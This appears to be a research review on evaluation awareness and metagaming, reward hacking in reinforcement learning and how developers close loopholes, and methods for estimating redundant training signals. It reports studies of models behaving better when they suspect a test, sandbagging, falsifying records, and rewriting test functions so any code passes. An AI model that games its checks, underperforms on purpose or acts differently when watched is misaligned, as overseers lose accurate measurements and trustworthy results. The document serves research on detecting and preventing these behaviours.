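A model's remarks about being tested do have some influence on its behaviour. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research describes experiments in which researchers edited a model's reasoning partway through. Deleting remarks about a test made covert misbehaviour more common, and inserting them made it less common, but neither edit accounted for all of the behaviour. Hobbhahn also reports that awareness still rose during a small training run after every test-aware example had been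 filtered out. The model therefore did not need examples of the habit in its training data to develop it.

### A broader signal than any test cue

A model can also reason about what earns a reward without deciding whether it is in a test. In March 2026, OpenAI called this "metagaming", meaning reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario's own story. A model can do this in training, in a test or in real use, and it may be wrong about what the scorer rewards. The term comes from tabletop games, where players metagame by using knowledge their characters don't have.

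OpenAI studied an early stage of training for its o3 model, in which reinforcement learning aimed only at improving capabilities. The share of alignment-test responses in which the model mentioned being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment environments. Such remarks stayed at zero on capability tests, but metagaming in general rose on both kinds of test. It also rose in scenarios where the length of the model's reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

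Making tests more realistic can remove signals such as artificial names, which predict a score only because testers happen to use them. It cannot remove the link between the score and what the scorer rewards, which holds by definition in every training environment, including perfectly realistic ones. OpenAI suggests that extensive reinforcement learning might select for metagaming in any sufficiently capable model because metagaming is so broadly useful.

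Later alignment training had inconsistent effects across tests. In a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a second, where the model could falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a third, which checks whether a model deliberately underperforms, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether metagaming fell so much in the second test because the model acquired better reasons for behaving well or only because it stopped writing its metagaming down. In real use, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT responses.

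### Does awareness cause bad behaviour?

One can object that none of this makes awareness harmful. People recognise exams and audits without becoming dishonest elsewhere, and a model that understands its situation will naturally notice when that situation is implausible. OpenAI accepts that metagaming is not harmful in itself. In one of its tests, the model reasoned increasingly about oversight during training, but its rate of misaligned actions was about the same at the end as at the start. Anthropic found no sign that Sonnet 4.5 was trying to fool its testers, and suspects that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

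Even this harmless mechanism would make test results misleading. If noticing a test reminds a model of its principles, it will behave better in tests than in situations without that reminder. The steering results support this concern for the honeypots, where misaligned actions rose from zero, but not for the financial crimes test, where they stayed at zero.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* sorted Qwen3-32B's reasoning by what the model thought was being tested. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it treated a request as a test of instruction-following than when it treated the request as a test of its limits. Suppressing awareness in general could therefore raise or lower compliance, depending on which interpretation had been more common.

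Ahlqvist and colleagues' results were similarly mixed. In more realistic audits, scores for concerning behaviour rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. Evaluation awareness may not explain these changes, because the revised audits also used subtler and more gradual temptations. GPT-5.5 had scored badly in the earlier audits mainly because it took drastic actions that nobody requested, which the revised audits seldom provoked.

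The evidence therefore supports measuring how much a model's behaviour depends on whether a situation looks like a test, rather than how often the model notices a test. Consistency training could directly reduce that dependence for cues that developers can add to or remove from a prompt, such as an announcement that the conversation is a test. The high stakes of a sabotage scenario are not such a cue, because they are part of the task.

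## What happens when reward hacks are closed one at a time?

Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing what the developers intended. A model may find such a flaw by reasoning about how developers score it, or by chance. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides these flaws into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing, and developers have to change the rule. In the second, the rule is reasonable but the environment lets the model get around the task, and developers have to fix a bug or restrict what the model can do.

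*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes a common training environment for coding. The model receives an old version of a software project and a description of a bug, and hidden tests check its fix. These tests only approximately measure whether the fix is correct. A model might fix the bug properly, find a copy of the published fix, tamper with the tests, or write code that handles only the tested cases. Training reinforces all of these strategies in the same way if they earn the same reward, and blocking one hack leaves the others available.

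Tests that accept wrong solutions are common in coding benchmarks. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) used single attacks to search for tasks with this flaw and found 23 among 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, 9 among 112 in DeepSWE and 2 among 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1. More persistent attacks would probably find more.

### A model has to try a hack before training can reward it

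Every photograph used to train a bird classifier includes a background, so the background can affect the classifier's weights from the first update. In reinforcement learning, the examples are the model's own attempts. If the model never tries a hack, training can't reinforce it, even if the hack would always earn full reward.

Suppose a model uses a certain hack in an average of one in 100,000 attempts. A training run with 300 steps and 256 attempts per step has 76,800 attempts, so the hack has a 46% chance of never occurring. A run with 25,000 attempts per step would produce it about once every four steps.

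Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, use this idea to predict which hack a model will exploit first. They define the exposure of a hack as

$$E = N\,p\,f,$$

where $N$ is the number of responses per training step, $p$ is how often the starting model produces the hack, and $f$ is how often the scoring wrongly accepts it. Exposure is therefore the number of times per step that training would initially reward the hack.

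Suppose a judge can wrongly accept three patterns of response, and each step has 256 responses.

| Pattern | Share of the model's responses | How often the judge accepts it | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5% | 70% | 4.5 |
| B | 1.0% | 90% | 2.3 |
| C | 4.0% | 15% | 1.5 |

A has the highest exposure, so the model should exploit it first. Developers would instead worry most about B if they audited only the judge, or about C if they looked only at the model's responses. In the experiments below, exploitation began after roughly 280/exposure steps, which would be around step 60 for A. Closing B would not change this. Closing A would delay exploitation until around step 120, when the model would start exploiting B.

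### Testing the prediction

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems with integer answers. A second model, the judge, compared each answer with the correct one and supplied the only reward. The 14 patterns were responses with no real mathematics, such as stray symbols, random text or an unsupported claim to be correct. Earlier work had shown that some judges accept such responses.

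The model produced such responses by itself only 19 times in 174,760, which would give an exposure below 0.03 even if a judge accepted all of them. The researchers therefore took 2,000 of the model's own correct answers, replaced some with the patterns, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting set. Each pattern replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the answers, with the amounts rotated across three starting models. This changed how often the model produced a pattern without changing how often a judge accepted it.

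The 36 main runs used seven judges. Twenty-four runs covered every combination of four judges, two difficulty levels and the three starting models. Nine more tested the other three judges on hard problems, and three were controls without planted patterns. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when the share of wrong but accepted answers matching it rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

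The model exploited a planted pattern in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. This was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only six of these runs, and the one the model produced most often in only two. In the main runs, the model never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92. It also first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure in six further runs with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data.

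Exposure had a smaller advantage in predicting which patterns would be exploited at all. In the 24 runs with the original four judges, ranking by exposure put an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for ranking by the judge's acceptance rate alone.

### What replaced a blocked pattern

The researchers repeated four runs, each with a rule blocking one pattern. In two, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the model exploited the same pattern as in the original run. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the model had exploited first. The model exploited another pattern instead, starting only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

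Exposure correctly named the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% it accepted among all the starting model's responses. This matters because the training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If $q$ is the average acceptance rate, a pattern initially gains ground at a rate roughly proportional to

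$$p\,(f-q).$$

This has the same form as the rule for Barzdukas and colleagues' mixture of policies. If the judge in the earlier example accepts 20% of all responses but only 15% of those with pattern C, training would discourage C, and closing A and B might be enough.

The same expression helps explain why exposure did not predict later takeovers. As the first pattern spreads, the average acceptance rise towards that pattern's own rate. Another pattern can then spread only if the judge accepts it even more often and the model still produces it. The model began to exploit a later pattern in six of the runs, including those with blocked patterns or only two planted ones. In all six, the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the first. Some of these later patterns had started with exposures as low as 0.89. In the example, B could eventually replace A even if nobody closed A.

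### Hacks spread when honest reward is scarce

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight tries. Of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in their problems, seven had exploitation on the hard problems alone and none on the easy ones. GRPO gives a rewarded response in a group of eight a weight of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}},$$

which is about 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of responses and 0.7 when it accepts 65%. An accepted hack therefore changes the model much more when few other responses earn a reward. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

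Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found a similar effect in coding. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, on programming problems and gave them permission to rewrite the function that tested their code. The prompts did not suggest using it. Hacking went through three phases:

1. For about ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but the new tests still contained checks that the models' own solutions failed.
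2. Until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success.
3. They then returned to rewriting the tests, this time so that any solution passed, and hacking became dominant.

Wu and Tang tested whether scarce reward caused the models to return to hacking. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking, though Llama did. They also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, and lower limits brought hacking back sooner in both models.

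The early failures also show why exposure has to be measured for a specific version of a hack. At first, the models often rewrote the tests but earned little by doing so. The same general hack became reliable once they changed how they rewrote them. Similarly, Lyu and colleagues audited exact strings because a judge's acceptance rate for one string could differ from the average for its kind by up to 67 percentage points.

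Even without closing loopholes, developers can influence how soon hacking becomes common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes. A model that hacked more often at the start could take longer to reach the point where half its attempts were hacks. Sampling more attempts per problem or starting with easy problems could make it reach that point sooner. The researchers suggest that starting with easy problems leaves hard ones for later, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks. They also fitted a simulator to a few small runs and used it to choose better problem orders. In real training, these orders delayed the point by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders.

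### Making a hack unprofitable

Developers can also leave a hack possible and try to remove the benefit of using it. Wu and Tang did this with a direction in the model's activations that represents taking shortcuts. They computed it from 60 pairs of sentences about subjects other than coding, one describing a shortcut and the other an honest approach. During training, they measured how far each attempt's activations lay along this direction and reduced the reward of attempts above their group's average. Their most successful version used

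$$r' = r\,\bigl(1 - 2\sigma(z)\bigr) \quad \text{for } z > 0,$$

where $r$ is the original reward and $z$ is the number of standard deviations above average. An attempt with the full reward of 3.5 and a $z$ of 1 would end up with about −1.6. Even an attempt just above average would lose nearly all its reward, so the method relies on honest solutions having low scores. The direction did separate the two well, ranking a hack above another attempt 97% of the time.

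The table shows how often the trained models hacked new problems when they had permission to rewrite the tests.

| Training | Phi-4-mini | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Hack available, no intervention | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| Direction removed while the model wrote | 72.3% | 53.4% |
| Penalty from an outside AI judge | 31.6% | 23.6% |
| Reward reduced using the direction | 24.9% | 15.1% |
| No permission to rewrite tests during training | 2.5% | 1.9% |

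Removing the direction from the activations while the model wrote its attempts worked poorly, perhaps because the weights could adapt around the blocked direction. Changing the reward worked much better, but only somewhat better than asking an outside judge whether each attempt looked like a hack. None of these worked nearly as well as withholding the permission during training. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting permissions is generally simpler and say they granted access to study hacking. The internal method would be more useful for hacks that developers can't close so easily. But this experiment had only one general route to the reward besides solving the problem, so it can't show whether suppressing one kind of hack leads to another.

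Inoculation prompting, which *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested on two small models, also leaves the hack available but changes what the model learns from using it.

### Patching loopholes while training continues

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) studied repeated patching with SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 reconstruct real rules, in areas such as airline tickets and drug patents, as they stood before institutions closed known loopholes. Another 20 are invented systems with planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those systems into fictional worlds.

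The model being trained reads the rules, the scoring and any patches, then writes plans for getting a high score. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes. A second language model simulates each plan's outcome and computes its score. Plans that violate a patch get no reward, and the others get more reward if they score higher than competing plans. After each round, every successful loophole gets a new written patch, and training continues with the longer list.

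After ten rounds, a model with 30 billion parameters had rediscovered 61.25% of the known loopholes in the real rules. Four other models found 46% to 52%. The table compares the first model's result with those of two methods that used the same number of plans but did not update the model.

| Method | Real rules | Invented rules | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling plans, no patches or training | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
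| Adding patches to the prompt, no training | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Training with patches | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Before training, the model found more than half of the real loopholes by sampling alone, and training raised that share by 7.5 percentage points. The loopholes were already public, so the model's pretraining data may have described some of them.

Discovery levelled off sooner in the fictional worlds, where the researchers had planted the loopholes, than in the real rules. In the fictional worlds, the first five strategies covered 50.55% of the known loopholes, and all later ones raised this to only 52.10%. In the real rules, coverage rose from 57.19% to 61.25%. Liu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for this modest difference. An invented system has one main weakness, so little remains after someone patches it, whereas real rules have several interacting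 weaknesses, and a model can move from one to another.

An artificial test bed can make patching look more effective than it is, because if researchers plant one flaw and close it, the model has no other planted flaw to exploit. It could also mislead researchers who are comparing methods, since training did worse than sampling from the untrained model in the fictional worlds but did best on the real rules.

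Liu and colleagues also extended training to 100 rounds on five of the real systems. The best scores mostly came early, but the number of loopholes kept growing, reaching between 12 and 65 per system. Many later plans used the same mechanism as earlier ones and differed only enough to comply with the wording of the patches, much as in Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked strategy. The airline system's 65 loopholes therefore probably came from fewer than 65 separate weaknesses, and a patch aimed at the shared mechanism might have closed many of them together.

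Multiplying the penalties for bad outcomes by 20 delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found. These results come from a simulation that a language model ran and scored, so they don't measure how well such plans would work against real institutions.

### Fixing the environment

Developers can sometimes close many hacks with one change to the environment. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested four such changes on 13 models, all released in 2025 or earlier. The models used tools to complete tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Possible hacks included reading leaked answers, skipping required steps and altering the scoring code.

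| Change | What it does | Hacking rate | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.5% | |
| Hardened evaluation boundaries | Keeps the grader out of the model's reach and rejects malformed output | 3.8% | 41.5% |
| Reduced file access | Removes files that the task doesn't require | 4.1% | 36.9% |
| Step verification | Checks that the model really did each step | 4.4% | 32.3% |
| Randomised outputs | Varies file names or adds codes that must carry through the task | 5.2% | 20.0% |
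| All four | | 0.8% | 87.7% |

The changes did not significantly reduce success on the tasks, which was 83.2% before and 82.8% after.

These results show little sign that models switched to another hack when one was blocked. If they had readily done so, each change would have had little effect by itself, and the combination would have reduced hacking by more than the sum of the separate reductions. Instead, the four separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, while the combined reduction was 5.7. But the changes may have overlapped enough to hide some switching. Thaman also tested finished models, which had no chance to learn new hacks by training further in the repaired environment.

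As in the training experiments, hacking increased when honest work was harder. Thaman made versions of the tasks that required more work but offered the same hacks, and the hacking rate rose for all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 0% to 1.2%, although neither increase was statistically significant by itself. An environment that seems safe with easy tasks may therefore need more fixes when developers add harder ones.

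*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the electronics company Xiaomi, describes how the developers closed reward hacks for a large training run. They removed leaked solutions from coding environments and restricted network access, then had an AI agent search for remaining hacks. The agent found many that the developers had not seen during earlier training, and searches after each cleanup repeatedly found more. The developers continued until the agent could not find a successful hack in any environment.

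They also audited attempts during training and set the reward for confirmed hacks to zero. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout the final run, or fewer than 500 of the about 25,000 attempts per step. Undetected hacks could still have earned a reward.

### Do developers need to close only a few hacks?

Perhaps most flaws never matter because models rarely try to exploit them. In Lyu and colleagues' three control runs without planted patterns, no exploitation appeared in 300 steps, even with the most vulnerable judge. The coding audit also supports this view. At least 8% of DeepSWE tasks accept a wrong solution, but a review of 1,344 passing leaderboard results found only 12 wrong ones. Developers could measure which hacks a model is likely to find, close those, and leave the rest for later.

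The pessimistic view is that stronger models and longer training will reach more of those flaws. How many more depends on how quickly the flaws become rare. Suppose an environment has 100 flaws, the scoring accepts each one 80% of the time, and a flaw matters only if its exposure is at least 1.92. With 256 responses per step, a flaw then matters only if the model tries it in at least 0.94% of responses.

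| How often the current model tries each flaw | Flaws that matter now | Flaws that matter if a new model tries each four times as often |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, halving each time | 2 | 4 |
| 2%, 1%, 0.67%, 0.5% and so on, 2% divided by the flaw's rank | 2 | 8 |

Both environments initially have two hacks to close, so closing them would look equally successful in both. The threshold of 1.92 comes from one small model and probably depends on the training set-up. For example, a larger batch contains more examples of rare hacks but also averages each one with more ordinary responses.

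More capable models don't necessarily hack more. In Thaman's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 had similar success rates (88.5% and 87.9%), but Opus 4.5 hacked 0% of the time and o3 hacked 11.8%. Training seems to matter a great deal. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model, but V3 hacked 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning directly from that base, hacked 13.9%. Their training differed in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. A more capable model may also solve more problems honestly, so hacking would give it less of an advantage until developers gave it harder problems.

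Other evidence favours the pessimistic view. Deng and colleagues found that a model that rarely hacked at first could still discover a hack and use it much more often as training continued. Hacking one kind of task may also affect a model's other behaviour. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* that a model trained to game coding tasks became more sycophantic without any reward for sycophancy. The Xiaomi agent's discoveries show that an environment can contain many workable hacks that a model hasn't yet used in training.

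Deng and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) as reporting that hacks and loopholes had begun to outpace efforts to filter or fix them. In a later assessment of security incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance. It said it had renewed its efforts to repair environments that encourage misaligned behaviour and to remove some of them from training.

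## How could redundancy in a real training environment be estimated?

Researchers who plant four shortcuts in a set of photographs know how many they planted, but developers who want to repair a real training environment don't start with a list of shortcuts. They need to estimate how many signals predict the training target and how easily each could replace the others. The second estimate is harder because it depends on which other signals are present.

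### Redundant, unique and joint information

Information theory measures in bits how much a signal reveals about a target. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) describes partial information decomposition, a method that divides the information two signals carry about a target into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. Redundant information is available from either signal alone, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together.

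Two examples with a one-bit target show the extremes. If both signals are copies of the target, the whole bit is redundant. If the target is 1 only when exactly one of the signals is 1 (their exclusive-or), either signal alone gives no information about the target, and the whole bit is joint. The table also includes two cases in which each signal matches the target 90% of the time.

| The two signals | Information in either alone | In both together | Lost by dropping one |
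|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copies of the target | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Inputs of an exclusive-or | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Right 90% of the time, identical errors | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits | 0 |
| Right 90% of the time, independent errors | 0.53 bits | 0.74 bits | 0.21 bits |

A common way to measure a feature's importance is to drop it, retrain the model and see how much worse the model does. With two perfect copies, dropping either costs nothing, so this test scores both as useless, although dropping both would cost everything. Testing each signal alone avoids that mistake but scores both inputs of an exclusive-or as useless. Developers therefore need both tests, and the difference between the results is informative:

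$$\underbrace{(\text{unique} + \text{redundant})}_{\text{alone}} - \underbrace{(\text{unique} + \text{joint})}_{\text{lost by dropping}} = \text{redundant} - \text{joint}.$$

A positive difference shows that the signals share some information. A difference of zero is ambiguous, because large amounts of redundant and joint information could cancel each other out.

Estimating redundancy requires a definition of it, and researchers have proposed several. For each value of the target, Williams and Beer take the smallest amount of information that any signal provides about it, then average over the values. This measure ignores whether the signals err on the same examples, so two signals that are each 90% accurate have 0.53 bits of redundant information whether their errors are independent or identical. *A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy* (Kolchinsky, 2019) derives a different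 measure. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) calls it surprisingly difficult to find a decomposition without negative parts even for three signals. The number of parts grows from 4 for two signals to 18 for three and 166 for four. In practice, it is simpler to measure how much worse a model performs when developers remove signals one at a time and in groups.

### Information that a model can use

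An intercepted message may fully determine an opponent's plans but still be useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to introduce usable information, which counts only what a given class of models can extract. For a given class, input and target, it is

$$\text{usable information} = L_{\text{without input}} - L_{\text{with input}}.$$

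The first term is the lowest average loss that a model in the class can achieve without the input, and the second is the lowest with it. Researchers estimate the difference by training one model of each kind and comparing their losses on held-out data. Xu and colleagues prove that for model classes of limited complexity, the estimate approaches the true value as the dataset grows.

Usable information depends on the model. A model that can only take a weighted vote of its inputs gets no usable information from the exclusive-or example, even when it sees both inputs, while a network that can compute exclusive-or gets the whole bit. A small model may easily tell whether an answer sounds confident but be unable to check its facts, so correctness would carry little usable information for it. Developers should therefore measure redundancy with a model similar to the one they plan to train.

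*Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) applied these measures to preference data. One dataset, SHP, contains pairs of Reddit comments and labels the one with more upvotes as preferred. The researchers trained T5-base, a small language model, to predict the preferred comment from different versions of each pair.

| What the measurement compares | Usable information |
|---|---|
| Both comments in full | 0.117 bits |
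| Only the difference in length | 0.066 bits |
| Comments of equal length, after repeating the shorter one | 0.031 bits |
| What the full comments add to the difference in length | 0.069 bits |
| What the full comments add to the equal-length versions | 0.073 bits |

Length alone carries 0.066 bits of information about the target. For comparison, a signal that matches the target 70% of the time carries about 0.12 bits. Equalising length removes 0.073 bits, which is close to what length carries alone, so there is no sign that the rest of the text could replace it.

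These estimates are approximate. The information in length plus the information the full comments add to it comes to 0.135 bits, more than the 0.117 bits estimated for the full comments alone. T5 may use length better when it is stated than when it must be inferred from the text, or the gap may be estimation error. Repeating the shorter comment may also reveal which one was shorter, which would make the 0.031-bit estimate too high.

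Zhang and colleagues also discarded pairs in which one comment was more than twice as long as the other, which left 110,000 of 199,000 pairs. Training on the remaining pairs lowered preference accuracy by only 0.11%, but cut the average response from 108.8 words to 56.6. Developers who measured only accuracy would have missed this large change in behaviour.

### Finding features in preference data

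These tests require someone to suggest a feature such as length. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, find features automatically. Their method has three steps:

1. They convert each response in a pair into an embedding (a list of numbers representing its meaning) and subtract one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder then learns 32 features of these differences, about four of which are active for a typical pair.
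2. A language model describes each feature after seeing examples. The researchers keep a feature only if its description predicts its activity on other pairs.
3. A logistic regression estimates how each feature affects people's choices, controlling for length.

They applied this to seven preference datasets and compared the features' predictive power with that of a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B. The table gives the AUC for the five datasets they focus on. AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random pair in which people chose the first response above a random pair in which people chose the second. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

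| Dataset | Reward model | 32 features | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |

The average share is 67%. The features also seem meaningful to people. In Community Alignment, 60.4% of annotators' written explanations matched at least one of the four most active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

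However, the researchers chose the number 32; it is not an estimate of how many signals exist. On Community Alignment, 24 of the 32 features were distinct in meaning. Using 128 features raised the number of distinct ones to 72 but did not improve predictions. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that only 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of the signal in each of six datasets. Features with different descriptions can also be statistically redundant. For example, headings and bulleted lists may usually appear together.

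The unexplained remainder doesn't show how many signals there are either, because it could come from one strong signal, many weak ones, or combinations of features already on the list. The reward model also reads the prompt, but the features come only from the responses. On HH-RLHF, adding interactions between prompt and response raised the AUC of an embedding-based predictor from 0.647 to 0.674. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings probably don't represent correctness, so their results provide little evidence about the intended signal in the approval example.

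Even a perfect score would not rule out redundancy. If two features were perfect copies, either one alone would recover all the predictive power they share, and a model could still switch to the second if developers removed the first.

A further check comes closer to measuring redundancy. For each of five datasets, the researchers put the ten strongest features and length into a single regression. Of the 50 features, 43 still made a significant difference, so each of those added something the other nine in its dataset did not. This tests the effect of dropping one feature at a time, so it would miss perfect copies.

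The other check concerned Chatbot Arena, where refusing a request reduced a response's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points and avoiding sexual content reduced it by 14. The effect of avoiding sexual content remained when the researchers controlled for refusals and when they removed every pair with an explicit refusal. Developers who corrected only the votes against refusals could therefore leave a separate incentive to produce sexual content.

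### Training models to use different signals

Another way to look for substitutes is to train several models on the same data and push them to solve the task differently. Teney and colleagues do this by comparing the models' input gradients, which show how small changes to an image would affect each output. For two models $f_1$ and $f_2$, training adds the penalty

$$\cos^2\!\big(\nabla_x f_1(x),\, \nabla_x f_2(x)\big),$$

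which is zero when the gradients are perpendicular and the models respond to different changes.

They tested this on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, each picture predicted the label perfectly. An ordinary network learned only the digit, scoring 99.8% when the digit was informative and about 50% when only one of the other pictures was. Among eight models trained with the full method, the best for each picture scored 99.7%, 90.9%, 81.4% and 67.4%. Models trained on data where only one picture was informative had similar scores for that picture.

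The gradient penalty was not enough by itself, because different models could rely on different individual pixels. The researchers therefore added a second penalty on sensitivity to changes that don't occur in natural images. To learn which changes are natural, they used unlabelled collages in which the four pictures varied independently. Developers would need similar data for conversations, including examples that contain only some of the signals that usually occur together.

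The number of models that train successfully can differ from the number of signals. Each collage had four pictures, but the method worked with 4 to 24 models because larger groups learned finer details. The method can also miss signals, since every model has to fit the training data well. A signal that is right 60% of the time can't support such a model alone, but several such signals together could still outweigh the intended one. Teney and colleagues suggest that the number of successful models might indicate how underspecified a task is, but leave testing this to future work.

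### Removing signals until edits stop mattering

Nullspace projection repeatedly removes directions from a model's activations until a new classifier does no better than chance. Developers can similarly remove a signal from the data, retrain the model and look for the next one. But if the intended signal remains in the data, accuracy should not fall to chance, so developers need a different stopping rule.

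Alavi proposes one as part of a procedure called Peel:

1. Train a model normally and list possible edits, such as replacing the background of a photograph.
2. Apply each edit to held-out examples and measure the average change in the model's log-odds. Compare this with the change from edits known to be harmless, such as mirroring the photograph.
3. Audit a random sample of every edit that has a larger effect, and discard edits that too often change the right answer.
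4. Retrain with the remaining edits, then test the candidates again. Stop when no new candidate affects the model more than the harmless edits do.

Using log-odds matters because redundant signals can keep a prediction the same when one of them is reversed. Suppose the training data contain no errors, the intended signal has a strength of 1, and two unwanted signals each have a strength of 0.8. The margin is 2.6 when all three agree. Reversing either unwanted signal lowers it to 1.0, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Reversing both lowers it to −0.6, and the model gets the answer wrong. A procedure that stopped when no single edit changed a prediction would therefore stop before removing anything. This is also why such a test often missed all eight planted signals in the experiment with cats and dogs.

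With four planted signals, Peel found all of them in every run, almost exactly in order of strength. The audit always rejected an edit that swapped the animal. Accuracy on the worst combination was 71.3%, about the same as when Alavi used the known list of signals (70.9%). Without the audit, accuracy was 60.8%.

Real environments don't come with a list of candidate edits, so another version of the procedure compares the examples a model gets wrong with those it gets right most confidently, and has other AI models suggest what distinguishes the two groups. In one run on bird photographs, this version identified the watermark only in the second round, after retraining had addressed the model's reliance on the background, so a single audit of the original model would have missed it.

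Several problems can distort the resulting count:

- The comparison with harmless edits can be too easy to pass. With ordinary harmless edits, the procedure wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebos, such as replacing a background with another of the same type. It confirmed none when Alavi used placebos as the comparison.
- An edit may not remove its signal. When an image generator made the edits, only 14% to 43% of the accepted ones actually changed the type of background.
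- The search may find only superficial signals. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it confirmed only features of style. Training on all 12 available kinds of rewriting worked at least as well as training on any selection of them.

### What the certificate covers

Alavi also derives an upper limit on a trained model's error when signals change. Let $\hat{e}$ be the measured error on ordinary data and $\hat{\Gamma}_t$ the share of accepted edits of type $t$ that change the model's prediction. Let $\bar{\delta}_t$ be an upper limit, from the audit, on the share of those edits that alter the right answer. With high probability,

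$$\text{error} \le \hat{e} + \varepsilon + \max_t \frac{\hat{\Gamma}_t + \varepsilon_t}{1 - \bar{\delta}_t},$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon_t$ allow for sampling error.

Suppose a model's error is 2%, the worst edit changes 3% of its predictions, and an audit of 50 edits finds no bad ones. The audit only shows with 95% confidence that fewer than 5.8% of edits are bad, so at least 94.2% are good. Adding one percentage point to each of the first two figures to allow for sampling error gives an error limit of (2 + 1) + (3 + 1)/0.942, or about 7.2%. (The actual certificate uses slightly stricter limits because several guarantees must hold at once.) On the bird photographs, the certified errors were 7.8% to 8.9%, while the measured errors were 1.6% to 1.8%.

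The certificate applies only to the kinds of edit that developers tested. It covers mixtures of single edits, such as some photographs with new backgrounds and others with their watermarks removed, but not photographs with both changes. It also doesn't limit the error in groups where an unwanted signal always points to the wrong answer. The proof assumes that the validator accepts edits regardless of what an example contains. If the validator mostly rejected edits that would expose the model's mistakes, the certificate could greatly understate the model's error. Developers also need new data and a new audit, because they used the original data and audit to choose the edits.

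No analysis of the training data alone can remove the first limitation, because someone has to know which signal is the intended one. Alavi proves this by taking a dataset with one intended and one unwanted signal and swapping which one is called intended. The data stay the same, but the right answer reverses in every case where the signals disagree, so a model that gets 90% of those cases right under one description gets 10% right under the other.

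### Auditing a reinforcement learning environment

Before reinforcement learning begins, developers can check how responses are scored and sample the starting model's responses to estimate how often a hack would be rewarded. If a hack doesn't appear in 10,000 responses, its true rate could still be about 0.03%, or seven or eight hacks in a training step with 25,000 attempts.

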